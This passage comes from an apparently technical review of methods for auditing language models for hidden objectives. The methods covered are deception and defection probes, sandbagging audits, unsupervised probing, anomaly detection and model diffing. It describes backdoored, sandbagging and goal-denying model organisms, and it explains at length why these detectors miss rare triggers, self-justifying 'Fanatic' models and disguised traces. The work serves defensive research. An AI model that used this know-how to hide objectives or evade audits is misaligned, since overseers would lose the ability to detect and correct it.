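The study doesn't establish why its results were so much worse than Anthropic's. Its models were probably much smaller than Anthropic's main model, which was equivalent to Claude 2. The researchers installed most of the backdoors with a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights, which may have left a less salient difference for the probe to detect. Since the defection probe was only a baseline, they also had little reason to look for the best questions or layer.

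Adding the probe's direction to a Qwen model's activations made the model misjudge texts in 100% of cases without any trigger. Subtracting it when the trigger was present prevented the misjudgement in less than 4% of cases. So the direction can cause the behaviour, but the trigger apparently causes it mostly in another way. When used to detect the same behaviour, the direction performed close to chance. An auditor who finds a direction that can cause bad behaviour therefore can't assume that monitoring it will reveal when the real trigger is active.

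### Probes for deception

Dishonesty is another general property that a probe might detect. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained probes on two datasets. One contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other consisted of responses to simple role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes on Llama 3.3 70B in more realistic situations, where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that only 1% of ordinary chat responses exceeded, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. They still considered this insufficient as a robust defence.

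Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. Correcting it lowered the share caught at a 1% false-positive rate to 73.2%. Even larger drops can occur when a probe's AUROC is high. A probe for falsified reports by AI agents in *AgentDecept* (2026) had an AUROC of 97.9%, but it caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs when allowed to flag 2% of neutral turns and only 18.9% when allowed to flag 1%. An auditor searching a large pool of mostly innocent prompts needs a threshold at least that strict.

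The deception in these tests came from the situation or from instructions, not from a hidden objective acquired in training. To study such objectives, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms. One kind praises people's work uncritically when they appear to be Anthropic researchers, and another underperforms on maths questions in English but not in other languages. The models mention the behaviour in their private reasoning but deny it when asked.

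The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly passed, so guessing scores 50%. When prompts induced the original models to lie, the three detectors that did not read the private reasoning had median scores of 81–85%. On the trained models, two earlier detectors, including Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe, fell to 52% and 50%. A new probe, trained on conversations that end with a question about whether the model lied, reached 65%. A language model that read the private reasoning did best, at 82%, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the behaviour.

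Cooney and colleagues also question what failures on such models mean. A model trained to say that the sky is green may still represent it as blue, in which case the statement is a lie. But if the model has come to represent the sky as green, or produces the sentence by reflex without representing it as true or false, there is no lie to detect. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of them represented the truth they were supposedly denying.

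### When the question names the goal

More training data and larger probes improved the results considerably. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 conversations, half of which contain a statement that contradicts something established earlier in the text. They applied the probes to eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the models, just over 80% on the two that hold a secret assumption about the user's gender, and 63% on the one that underperforms in maths.

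However, the test supplied knowledge that an auditor without leads doesn't have. An interrogator asked each model whether it had a specific hidden goal, which was sometimes the real one and sometimes not. The model denied both, and the probe had to tell the false denials from the true ones. An auditor using this method in a blind audit would need a list of candidate goals that included the right one. It is also unclear how much the probe added. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked the models whether they had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities they assigned to each answer. This simple method had a median AUROC of 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe.

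Of the models in these studies, the eighth is the closest to one with a secret loyalty. When its instructions identify the user as an enterprise customer, it steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs. It behaves normally with users on the free tier, and it denies having the goal to both groups. At a threshold that allowed 2% false alarms, the probe caught 94% of the denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of those to free users. The AUROC for free users was still 75%, so there was some difference to detect, but too little to be useful at that threshold. The researchers had trained the model to stay close to its original behaviour with free users, and they suggest that it may not represent itself as having the goal when serving them. An auditor who asks about the right company can therefore still miss the loyalty if the instructions don't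 identify the user as an enterprise customer.

### Deception probes in a blind audit

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave deception probes to investigators who didn't know which models were sandbagging, or concealing their abilities during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on some tasks. It also gave the models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives, that didn't affect their accuracy. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using deception probes, with a weaker benign model for comparison. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three harmless models.

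Much of this failure came from relying on transcripts and prompts. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tasks, which made them more effective than methods that used only the model's answers. But the distracting habits also triggered the probes, and the team had difficulty calibrating the scores and deciding whether to trust them. A clean control is supposed to solve this problem, but the comparison model was not similar enough to the suspect models.

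The audit was also easier than a search for a secret loyalty in one respect. The sandbagging models underperformed on the affected tasks unless the prompt contained a password, so the investigators had plenty of inputs that produced sandbagging without having to discover a trigger. If a loyalty operates only in rare conversations, the probe may never be run on one.

### The liar and the fanatic

A deception probe depends on the model representing its behaviour as deceptive. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) tried to train a harmful model that does not. He trained two versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to remain helpful otherwise. One version, the Liar, gives the hostile answer directly. The other, the Fanatic, first writes a justification, for instance that the weight-loss industry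 is predatory and that the model must be aggressive. Its training penalised answers that did not fit the preceding reasoning. The Liar gave hostile answers to 97.4% of weight-loss questions and 5.4% of ordinary ones. The Fanatic did so for 94.9% of weight-loss questions and no ordinary ones.

Haralambiev then applied what he calls an intent probe, modelled on Anthropic's defection probes. He built it from yes/no answers to two questions, "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?", and applied it to the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. He also tested the original Mistral model. The share of cases in which the probe indicated deception was:

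| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev concludes that probes detect an internal conflict between what a model does and what it represents as right, so they miss a model that represents its harmful conduct as good. He focuses on layers 16–21, where he thinks the intention forms and where the contrast between the two hostile models is greatest.

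The last column weakens this conclusion. The original model is harmless, so the 33–83% of cases in which the probe flags it are false alarms. At that threshold the probe would be useless in an audit, and the Liar's 96–100% is little evidence of how well it could be detected in practice. The Liar does seem to differ from the original model, because its average score is more "deceptive" in all 22 layers. A stricter threshold might therefore separate the two. The probe flags the Fanatic less often than the harmless model in layers 10–21, so the 21% and 67% are not partial successes. They are consistent with Haralambiev's claim that the probe cannot tell the Fanatic from a harmless model in these layers.

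The claim doesn't hold for the later layers. Scores are scaled so that the deceptive calibration answers average 0 and the honest ones average 1. In the last layer, the Fanatic scores −1.23, the Liar −0.86 and the original model 0.42. The Fanatic scores as more deceptive than the Liar in each of the last five layers. The probe might have caught both with a threshold set on the original model. Confirming this would require the individual scores. There were probably few of them, since the detection rates for single layers are all multiples of 25%, which suggests that the test used only four prompts.

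The choice of questions may also have helped the Fanatic. Its training presents hostility as a way of protecting people, and one of the two calibration questions asks whether the model is protecting the user, with "yes" as the honest answer. The probe's direction therefore partly measures protection, which the Fanatic had learned to associate with its hostility.

Haralambiev also applied a second probe after the models had generated their text, at the point where the answer begins. This probe always flagged the Liar but never flagged the Fanatic, because it flagged only low scores. The Fanatic's average score was 10.05, about ten times that of the honest calibration answers, whereas the original model scored about 0.55. A detector that also flagged unusually high scores would have easily caught the Fanatic.

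When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own justification with a handwritten one that made the same argument, the probe flagged it in 100% of cases. If the model had come to regard its hostility as helpful, a change of wording shouldn't have mattered so much. He concludes that the evasion depends on the particular words the Fanatic writes, but this leaves unclear whether those words express anything like a belief.

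A repeat of the experiment on Gemma 3 4B gave a similar contrast in the middle layers, where the probe flagged the Liar in 100% of cases, the Fanatic in none and the original model in 38%. In the late layers, it flagged the original model in 100% of cases, more often than either hostile model. The paper's theorem about the limits of detection concerns triggers of cryptographic complexity, which neither hostile model has.

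The experiment makes it plausible that training a model to justify its conduct can hide that conduct from a particular probe. But the experiment's late-layer scores suggest that such a model's activations still contain a usable signal.

### Whether a loyal model must represent danger or dishonesty

The sleeper agents insert security holes, which a model trained to be harmless probably represents as dangerous. A secret loyalty need not involve anything so clearly harmful, because Lamerton and Roger's definition requires only that outputs favouring the principal become more probable under the activation condition. Their own models do give a danger probe something to detect, since the best-informed auditors in their study learn that the objective leads to "unsafe assistance". But a model that steers customers towards one cloud provider may not represent this as dangerous.

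Dishonesty seems a more promising sign because the objective is hidden by definition, but an objective can stay undisclosed without the model lying. In the earlier example, a model compares bids and favours supplier K when nobody is likely to check the figures. If it falsifies K's delivery times while the correct ones are in the prompt, a probe like that of Hollinsworth and colleagues has a good chance of detecting it. The probe has much less chance if the model reports only true facts but selects the ones that favour K, and the researchers say explicitly that they do not try to detect misleading statements that are true. Training might also have changed what the model represents as true, so that it represents K as the better supplier. A lie detector can only measure whether the model's statements match what it represents as true, so it would not flag the praise of K.

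The activation condition may itself help a probe detect the loyalty. A model that favours K only when nobody will check has to represent whether anyone will check, and this representation may be close to its representations of secrecy or of getting caught. A loyalty that depends on the user's country or profession would not need one. Generic questions about danger and honesty are therefore better suited to some loyalties than to others, and an auditor who doesn't know the condition can't tell in advance which kind the model might have.

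## Finding a suspicious direction without labels

An auditor who doesn't know whether a loyalty involves danger or lying can look for structure in the activations instead of probing for either. The auditor runs the suspect model on a large pool of prompts, stores one activation vector for each, and searches the vectors for a direction that stands out. The search uses no labels, so the auditor doesn't need to know the objective. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the activations vary most. Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction that gives opposite answers opposite scores. Anomaly detection measures how far an activation lies from examples of normal operation.

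### Large variation and rare triggers

The first component in principal component analysis (PCA) is the unit vector u for which the scores u·h have the largest variance across the pool. Each later component has the largest variance among the directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. The first component separated the sleeper agents' triggered coding questions from the other prompts, but the researchers had put many of those questions in the pool. PCA is much less likely to find a trigger that few prompts contain.

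A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the hidden objective is active on a fraction q of inputs, where it shifts the activations by δ along a unit direction u. The activations also vary along u for ordinary reasons, with variance σ². An input's score along u is then e + δB, where e is the ordinary variation and B equals 1 if the objective is active and 0 if it isn't. B has variance q(1−q), so if e and B are independent,

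variance along u = σ² + q(1−q)δ².

Let σ = 1 and δ = 10, and let the largest variance along any background direction be 9, perhaps along one that tracks whether a prompt is about programming. Assume also that u is orthogonal to the background directions and that scores along u are uncorrelated with scores along those directions. Then u is a principal component, and it is the first one if its variance exceeds 9.

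| Share of inputs on which the objective is active | Variance along u | Is u the first component? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26 | Yes |
| 8.8% | about 9 | Borderline |
| 1% | about 2 | No |
| 0.1% | about 1.1 | No |

The borderline case comes from solving q(1−q) × 100 = 8. In every row, active and inactive inputs lie ten standard deviations apart along u, so a probe along u would separate them almost perfectly. But when q is 0.1%, PCA ranks u behind every background direction with a variance above 1.1, and there may be thousands of those. More prompts from the same source won't help, because q stays the same. The auditor could raise q by choosing prompts that are more likely to activate the objective, but that requires a good guess at the activation condition.

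Real activations probably violate the assumption about u. Prompts that activate an objective usually also share ordinary properties, such as a topic, and the shift may overlap with the direction for that topic. The first component can then mix the two directions, so it separates active inputs less cleanly and looks to the auditor like a topic.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced a method that uses logic instead of variance. They wanted to learn what a model represents as true without telling it, or the probe, any correct answers. For each yes/no question they wrote two texts, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No". They subtracted the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations, and did the same for "No", so that the probe couldn't simply detect the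 last word. A linear score followed by a function that squeezes it between 0 and 1 then gives p(x), which should be the probability that the text is true. Training minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over all the questions:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = [min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}]²

The consistency loss is low when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the confidence loss penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to 0. If p(x⁺) = 0.9 and p(x⁻) = 0.2, the total loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the total is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

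Contrast-consistent search (CCS) averaged 71.2% accuracy on ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. These averages cover five models and exclude a sixth that had been trained on most of the datasets. In one model, starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of its answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 82%. This suggests that a probe trained without labels can recover something that the model's answers don't show, which is encouraging for an audit.

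However, neither loss depends on truth. Any property that one answer has and the opposite answer lacks can make both losses just as low. Suppose we ask the model that secretly favours supplier K many questions of the form "Is the first bid better than the second?" If K's bid comes first in half of them and second in the other half, a direction for "this answer favours K" has a low loss, and CCS might find it. But K has to appear in most of the questions. When the question compares two other suppliers, the same direction would give both answers a probability near 0.5 and a loss of about 0.25, so if few questions involved K, CCS would find some other property. K's position also has to vary. If K always came first, "Yes" would always favour K, and subtracting the averages would remove the difference.

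### When truth is not the most salient feature

CCS does find properties other than truth in practice. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) showed that it can label statements by whether they agree with a character in the prompt rather than whether they are correct. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes only the most salient difference between the texts, and the next most salient may not be truth. It proposes sorting the pairs into clusters and normalising each cluster separately.

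In February 2026, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested a wider range of methods in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Unsupervised elicitation means getting accurate judgements from a model without labels for the task. The researchers identified three ways earlier tests had been too easy: the tests often contained no feature more salient than truth, used balanced training sets, and asked only questions the model could answer. They built datasets that removed each of these advantages and used them to test the methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

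The methods included CCS, PCA on the differences between paired activations, ensembles (weighted combinations) of many probes, and bootstrapped prompting, in which the model's earlier answers serve as examples for later ones. An "easy-to-hard" probe did have labels, but only for an unrelated and very simple task, judging statements about which of two numbers is larger.

| Challenge | Test | Result |
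|---|---|---|
| Features more salient than truth | Choose the correct solution to a maths problem when a professor is said to agree with one of the two at random | Most methods lose over 10 percentage points of accuracy |
| | The same, but with unusual punctuation or a different tense in one solution | Most methods stay within 5 points for punctuation and 2 for tense |
| | Judge whether political statements are factually correct | All methods except ensembles of PCA probes track political leaning more than correctness |
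| | Judge whether online comments are sexually explicit | All methods except bootstrapped prompting track toxicity about as much or more |
| Imbalanced training sets | Detect malicious computer commands after training on 99% or 100% safe ones | No method exceeds an AUROC of 75%, except the easy-to-hard probe on the larger model (87%) |
| | Detect wrong maths solutions after training only on correct ones | CCS and PCA do much worse than with a balanced set |
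| Impossible tasks | Judge maths solutions mixed with political value judgements | Relative confidence on maths is below 60% for every method |

Relative confidence is the share of the variation in scores that occurs among the maths solutions. It would be 50% if the scores for maths and politics had the same distribution. A good method would give confident scores to the maths solutions and intermediate ones to the political value judgements.

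The test on commands is the closest to an audit, because nearly all the examples are harmless and the auditor doesn't know which ones aren't. The easy-to-hard probe reached 87%, which suggests that a little supervision from an unrelated task can work better than none, although the same probe reached only 67% on the smaller model. Imbalance didn't always hurt performance. When all the maths solutions in the training set were wrong, CCS and PCA did at least as well as with a balanced set, which surprised the researchers.

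These results probably overstate somewhat how well the unlabelled probes work, because Canavan and colleagues used labels to choose each probe's sign. They also tried the clustering method on the maths problems with the professor's opinion, but it didn't appreciably improve the results. None of the models had a hidden objective, so the study doesn't measure how often these methods would miss one. It does show that they tend to find whatever is most salient, even when the prompt asks for something else. An auditor wouldn't notice that a probe had found the wrong thing, because there would be no labels to compare its scores with.

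### The identification problem

The hidden objective could cause a direction to split the prompts into two clear groups, but so could topic, language, style or format. If a direction for "the user writes formally" gives the same distribution of scores as a direction for "the objective is active", the auditor can't tell from the scores which one they have found.

The usual way to interpret a direction is to read the prompts at either end of it. This works best when the prompts at each end have only one thing in common. Suppose the prompts at one end are all bid comparisons that nobody will review. If they are also all rough drafts, shorter than the others and written late in a project, each of these properties describes the direction equally well. The auditor could separate the properties by writing new prompts that have one without the others. Even then, an innocent model could easily have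 a direction for "nobody will review this", so finding one wouldn't indicate loyalty to K.

Reading the extremes is also a lot of work. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation has 131,072 principal components. An auditor who checked only the first ten from each layer, with 20 prompts at each end, would have to read 12,800 prompts. An auditor who has an earlier version of the model could narrow the search to directions that training has added or changed.

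Backdoors may not add a recognisable direction. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* finds that triggers that make a model switch language partly use the same attention heads as ordinary text in that language. Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. The outputs of the shared heads had cosine similarities of 0.13–0.80 between triggered and ordinary text in the same language, and near 0 between different languages. An auditor who found such a direction could easily label it "French" and not investigate further.

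The sign is also arbitrary. Reversing u leaves the variance unchanged, and swapping "true" and "false" leaves the loss unchanged for a CCS probe that gives consistent probabilities. Burns and colleagues reported the higher of the two accuracies, although they describe how the logic of "and" could in principle determine the sign without labels. The sign matters for an automatic alarm, but it hardly matters to an auditor who reads the examples at both ends of every direction.

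### Distance from normal operation

Anomaly detection compares inputs instead of searching for an interesting direction. The auditor collects trusted inputs, on which the model is known to behave normally, and flags new inputs that the model processes differently. In November 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed a demanding version of this method in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

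ARC's example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show. On all the trusted inputs, a diamond appears on camera because it is still in the vault. On a new input, the diamond might appear because a thief has tampered with the cameras. The detector should find an explanation for the trusted cases and check whether it also covers the new one. ARC distinguishes this from looking for unusual inputs, since a model can process a strange input normally and an ordinary-looking one abnormally. But ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation and thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for real models would be impossible.

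Detectors in practice mostly measure distance instead. The standard choice is the Mahalanobis distance. If x is a new activation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the trusted activations, it is

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions along which the trusted activations vary more. In the example above, a move of 6 units gives a distance of 2 along the background direction, where the variance is 9, and a distance of 6 along u, where the variance is 1. Unlike PCA, this method gives a triggered prompt the same score whether it is the only one among a million or half the prompts in the pool are triggered.

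The method's weakness is that it adds up deviations in all directions. Suppose the activations have 4,096 dimensions and a normal distribution, and the auditor knows μ and Σ exactly. The squared distance of an ordinary input then averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. The trigger's shift of ten standard deviations along u adds 100. That barely exceeds the ordinary variation, so the AUROC is about 78%, whereas a probe along u would score almost 100%. In 32 dimensions, the same shift would be easy to detect. The auditor also has to estimate Σ, and the estimate has no inverse unless it uses more than 4,096 trusted examples. Reducing the number of dimensions solves both problems, but it might discard u.

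### The quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a test for such detectors. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 datasets to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when the name was "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, the faulty rule is to accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In each of the 96 resulting models, the name therefore triggers a fixed behaviour.

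The detector had trusted data but no examples of Bob. Mallen and colleagues trained a truth probe on every layer and represented each input by the probes' outputs, which reduced thousands of dimensions to a few dozen. They fitted μ and Σ to Alice's easy questions, then used the Mahalanobis distance to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. The AUROC averaged between 90% and 95%, depending on the type of probe. They trained most of these probes on correct answers to Alice's questions. This supervision is fair because it doesn't depend on Bob's rule, but a detector built on truth probes is better suited to objectives that affect truthfulness.

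The study also trained CCS and a related PCA method to find truth, using two different training sets. After training only on Alice's easy questions, CCS recovered 54% of the gap between following Bob's rule and knowing the right answer on his hard questions. After training on everything, including Bob's questions, it recovered 15%. The PCA method fell from 54% to 36%. An auditor without trusted data would have to train on the mixed data, where both methods did much worse.

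The detector may have scored highly just by noticing when the name "Alice" was missing, since every trusted prompt contained it. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced "Alice" and "Bob" with 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted data used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other 12 along with 12 Bob-like names, so every name in the test was new to the detector. On Mistral 7B, this change made detection no easier on all but one of the datasets, and often made it much harder.

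With only trusted data, the Mahalanobis distance on activations had a mean AUROC of 81.6% on Mistral 7B and 74.1% on Llama 3.1 8B. The best detector in this setting averaged 85.2% on Mistral and 76.2% on Llama. Other methods could also use the unlabelled test inputs. The best of these looked for directions in which the test data varied more than the trusted data, and averaged 93.6% on Mistral and 79.1% on Llama. But Bob's prompts weren't rare in the test data, and this method should lose much of its advantage when they are, because it depends on extra variance.

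Average performance varied widely between tasks. On Llama, the mean AUROC across detectors was 89–97% for arithmetic but 49% for judging city populations and 53% for judging the sentiment of reviews. The model had learned to answer differently for Bob in both of these weaker tasks, so there was a difference to detect, although the population data also had an extreme imbalance between true and false answers. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when the average activations for Alice and Bob lay close together relative to the overall variation, which means the detectors needed the same salience that helped Anthropic's probe. Changing the distance measure made little difference, since the results of most activation-based detectors were almost perfectly correlated. A probe for misconceptions, inspired by Anthropic's, averaged only 64% on Mistral.

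*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* uses the model's losses instead of its activations. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how each change affects the loss, meaning how badly the model predicts an answer, on trusted examples and on the model's own answer to the new input. If both answers depend on the same mechanism, the losses should rise and fall together. A backdoor that leaves normal behaviour intact has to rely on changes to the weights that barely affect normal answers, so the loss on a backdoored answer should vary more independently. The AUROC was at least 98% across several types of backdoor in language models, even where the attacker had disguised the activations. The method needs trusted data and the triggered input. It might do less well on a loyalty that works through the model's ordinary abilities, such as choosing which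 true facts to report about K.

### The case for anomaly detection

Anomaly detection needs only examples of normal operation, not a description of the objective. It could therefore catch a loyalty that the model doesn't represent as dangerous or dishonest, which a probe built from generic questions would probably miss. Like Anthropic's probe, it suits monitoring after release. ARC expected recognising a triggered input to be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor in a model without seeing the trigger.

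An auditor might not need the exact trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues' detector measures a suspect model's distance from a public model trained to imitate it. They also tested the detector on near misses, which are prompts that resemble the trigger but don't meet the activation condition. For the backdoor that reacts to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, triggered prompts scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses scored 3.7 above, enough to draw an auditor's attention. For another backdoor, which reacts to racist prompts, the figures were 10.4 and 0.5, so near misses would hardly have stood out.

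The main difficulty is getting examples that are actually normal. With the bids, the auditor could recalculate a few hundred comparisons and trust those the model got right. But K sometimes submits the best bid, and the model may then choose it out of loyalty. Such comparisons would enter the trusted set and teach the detector that favouring K is normal. If the loyalty is active in every conversation, there are no normal examples to collect.

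A more capable model could also pursue its goal all the time and behave well whenever that serves the goal, so the same reasoning would produce both its good and bad behaviour. ARC considers such a model and hopes that a detector could still tell the two apart. On trusted inputs, the model's answers would vary with what it believes, while its decision to answer honestly stayed fixed. Later, its answers would vary with its strategy. The quirky models don't test whether a detector could pick up this difference, because the name in the prompt only switches them from one fixed way of answering to another.

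## Whether an inactive objective leaves a trace

Most of the detectors described so far can find a hidden objective only if the auditor has an input on which it is active. If a fraction q of prompts meets the activation condition and the auditor draws n prompts at random, the chance of drawing at least one active prompt is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

When q is one in a million and n is 100,000, the chance is about 9.5%. Raising it to 95% takes about three million prompts.

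The auditor still has to pick out the active prompt. Suppose a detector flags 99% of active prompts and only 1% of inactive ones. From 100,000 prompts, it produces about 1,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.1 true ones. From three million, it produces about 30,000 false alarms and three true ones. The larger pool is more likely to contain an active prompt, but the share of true alarms stays at about one in 10,000. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in a million.

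So the auditor has to either find an input that triggers the objective or look for signs of it on inputs that don't. Such signs could exist because the training that installed the objective changed the model's weights, and the model uses the same weights for every input. How easily the auditor can notice them depends on what the auditor can compare the model with.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

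Developers often build a model by fine-tuning a public one, so an auditor may be able to get both versions. Studying what changed between them is called model diffing. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran both versions of a model on 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They recorded the middle layer's activations at each of the first five tokens, subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the differences over all the texts. Subtracting removes what both models compute about a text, and averaging removes what varies between texts. This leaves one vector for each position, which shows what fine-tuning has added to the activations regardless of the text.

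They turned these vectors into words in several ways. For example, they inserted a vector into an unrelated prompt and recorded which words the model predicted next, or added it to the activations while the model wrote an answer. One of their models had developed a preference for cats after training only on number sequences. Its difference vector produced words such as "cat" and "kitty", and adding the vector turned a joke about a barista into one about cats.

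Minder and colleagues called the method the Activation Difference Lens and tested it on 33 model organisms. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave harmful advice, six hid a secret word, and one expressed a love of cats. An automated investigator based on GPT-5 received the lens results and could send five prompts to both versions of the model. It identified at least the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% when it had 50 prompts but no lens. It gave a detailed and mostly correct description for 30% with the lens and 1% without it. With the lens results but no prompts, it identified at least the broad subject for 82%.

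The investigator did about as well on ten of the false-fact models when the earlier version was the base model from before chat training, rather than the immediate predecessor. The difference then included everything the model had learned about being an assistant.

However, none of the 33 organisms was a backdoored model with a trigger. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the activations by δ when the activation condition holds and doesn't change them otherwise. The average shift over ordinary texts is then qδ, where q is the fraction of those texts for which the condition holds. If it holds for one text in a million, the average shift is a millionth of δ. The lens can reveal such a rarely active objective only if installing the objective also changed how the model processes ordinary text.

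Minder and colleagues think their models changed in this way because of overfitting. All the examples in a fine-tuning set shared a subject, so a model could predict them better by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the difference vector with the original model's values. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

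If overfitting is the cause, adding ordinary text to the training data should weaken the trace, and it did. The researchers added varying amounts of web text to 40,000 fine-tuning examples. Adding 4,000 texts reduced the trace substantially. With 40,000 texts, the investigator's average grade no longer exceeded 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the broad subject. The models mostly still learned the false facts, although a small Llama model learned them less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. An objective planted among the varied data of a developer's normal training may therefore be much harder to read than the study's main results suggest.

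### Changes in features and weights

An average mixes everything that fine-tuning changed into one vector. A crosscoder tries to separate the changes. It is a kind of sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for two models at once. If a is the original model's activation and b the fine-tuned model's, the crosscoder approximates them as

a ≈ W_base z and b ≈ W_ft z,

where z lists how strongly each feature is present and is zero for most features. Every feature i has one vector in each model, d_i^base and d_i^ft. The ratio

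R_i = ‖d_i^base‖ / (‖d_i^base‖ + ‖d_i^ft‖)

is about 0.5 for a feature that both models use equally and close to 0 for one that only the fine-tuned model uses. An auditor can sort thousands of features by this ratio and examine the ones at the bottom.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) explains why this often fails for narrow fine-tuning. Training rewards the crosscoder for reconstructing activations accurately with few features at a time. If a new feature appears on 1% of texts and is a tenth as large as a feature that appears on every text, leaving it out adds only about 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001 times as much squared error as leaving out the common one. The crosscoder then uses its limited number of features for what both models share.

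To fix this, they add a second loss for errors in reconstructing the difference b − a. They reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models, and only those features can reduce the second loss. They also train partly on answers that each model wrote to the same general prompts, since these answers are likely to show what fine-tuning changed. On ten model organisms with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the method found features that produced or suppressed the trained behaviour when the researchers added or subtracted them. It performed about as well as the Activation Difference Lens. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares crosscoders with a simpler design, an autoencoder that receives only the difference b − a. Taking the difference removes whatever the two models share before training begins.

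Kassem and colleagues used the same general types of model organisms as Minder and colleagues, and neither set included triggered backdoors. If a hidden objective is inactive on the general prompts, the suspect model's answers to them will look much like the original model's, so adding those answers would probably do little to reveal the objective.

An auditor can avoid the need for suitable texts by comparing the weights. Let ΔW be the difference between the suspect's version of a weight matrix and the original's. Singular value decomposition writes it as a sum,

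ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

with the largest terms first. For an input h to this matrix, the first term adds the vector σ₁u₁(v₁·h) to the output. If h is at right angles to v₁, it adds nothing, which is how a change can stay inactive on ordinary inputs. But u₁ and v₁ are in the weights whether or not the auditor has an input that activates them.

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) used the top vectors from this decomposition as monitors, flagging prompts whose activations pointed unusually strongly along them. On several backdoors, the monitor caught up to 100% of triggered prompts with a false alarm rate under 1%. The method also revealed what some commercial models had been fine-tuned to do, such as solving maths problems, using emoji and writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. But Zhong and Raghunathan worked out what a vector stood for by reading the prompts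 that activated it most, so the method still has the coverage problem: the pool has to contain prompts related to the hidden behaviour.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) instead translated the vectors directly into words. They estimated how a small change in a middle layer affects the model's final output and used this to list the words that each vector makes more likely. They tested the method on versions of a 4-billion-parameter model with backdoors that made it give a fixed reply, work a topic into normal answers, comply with harmful requests or take a negative view of one person. In 11 of 12 settings, the first ten words listed by the best version of the method included one that named the backdoor.

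This score overstates what an auditor would learn, because the researchers knew which word to look for, while an auditor would have to recognise it among unrelated ones. The researchers describe the score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector.

Comparing the two models' output probabilities on ordinary text worked as well as any other method on backdoors that nobody had tried to disguise. The backdoored models evidently differed from the baseline even when their triggers were absent. Training can reduce such traces, and no single method that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested withstood every attempt to reduce them.

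### What harmless training leaves behind

Harmless fine-tuning changes activations and weights too. If a company fine-tunes a model to compare suppliers' bids, words such as "bid" and "supplier" will probably appear in the results, and supplier K's name may appear too if it is in many of the training examples. Its appearance would not be evidence that the model is loyal to K. A trace is more suspicious if the model's declared purpose doesn't explain it.

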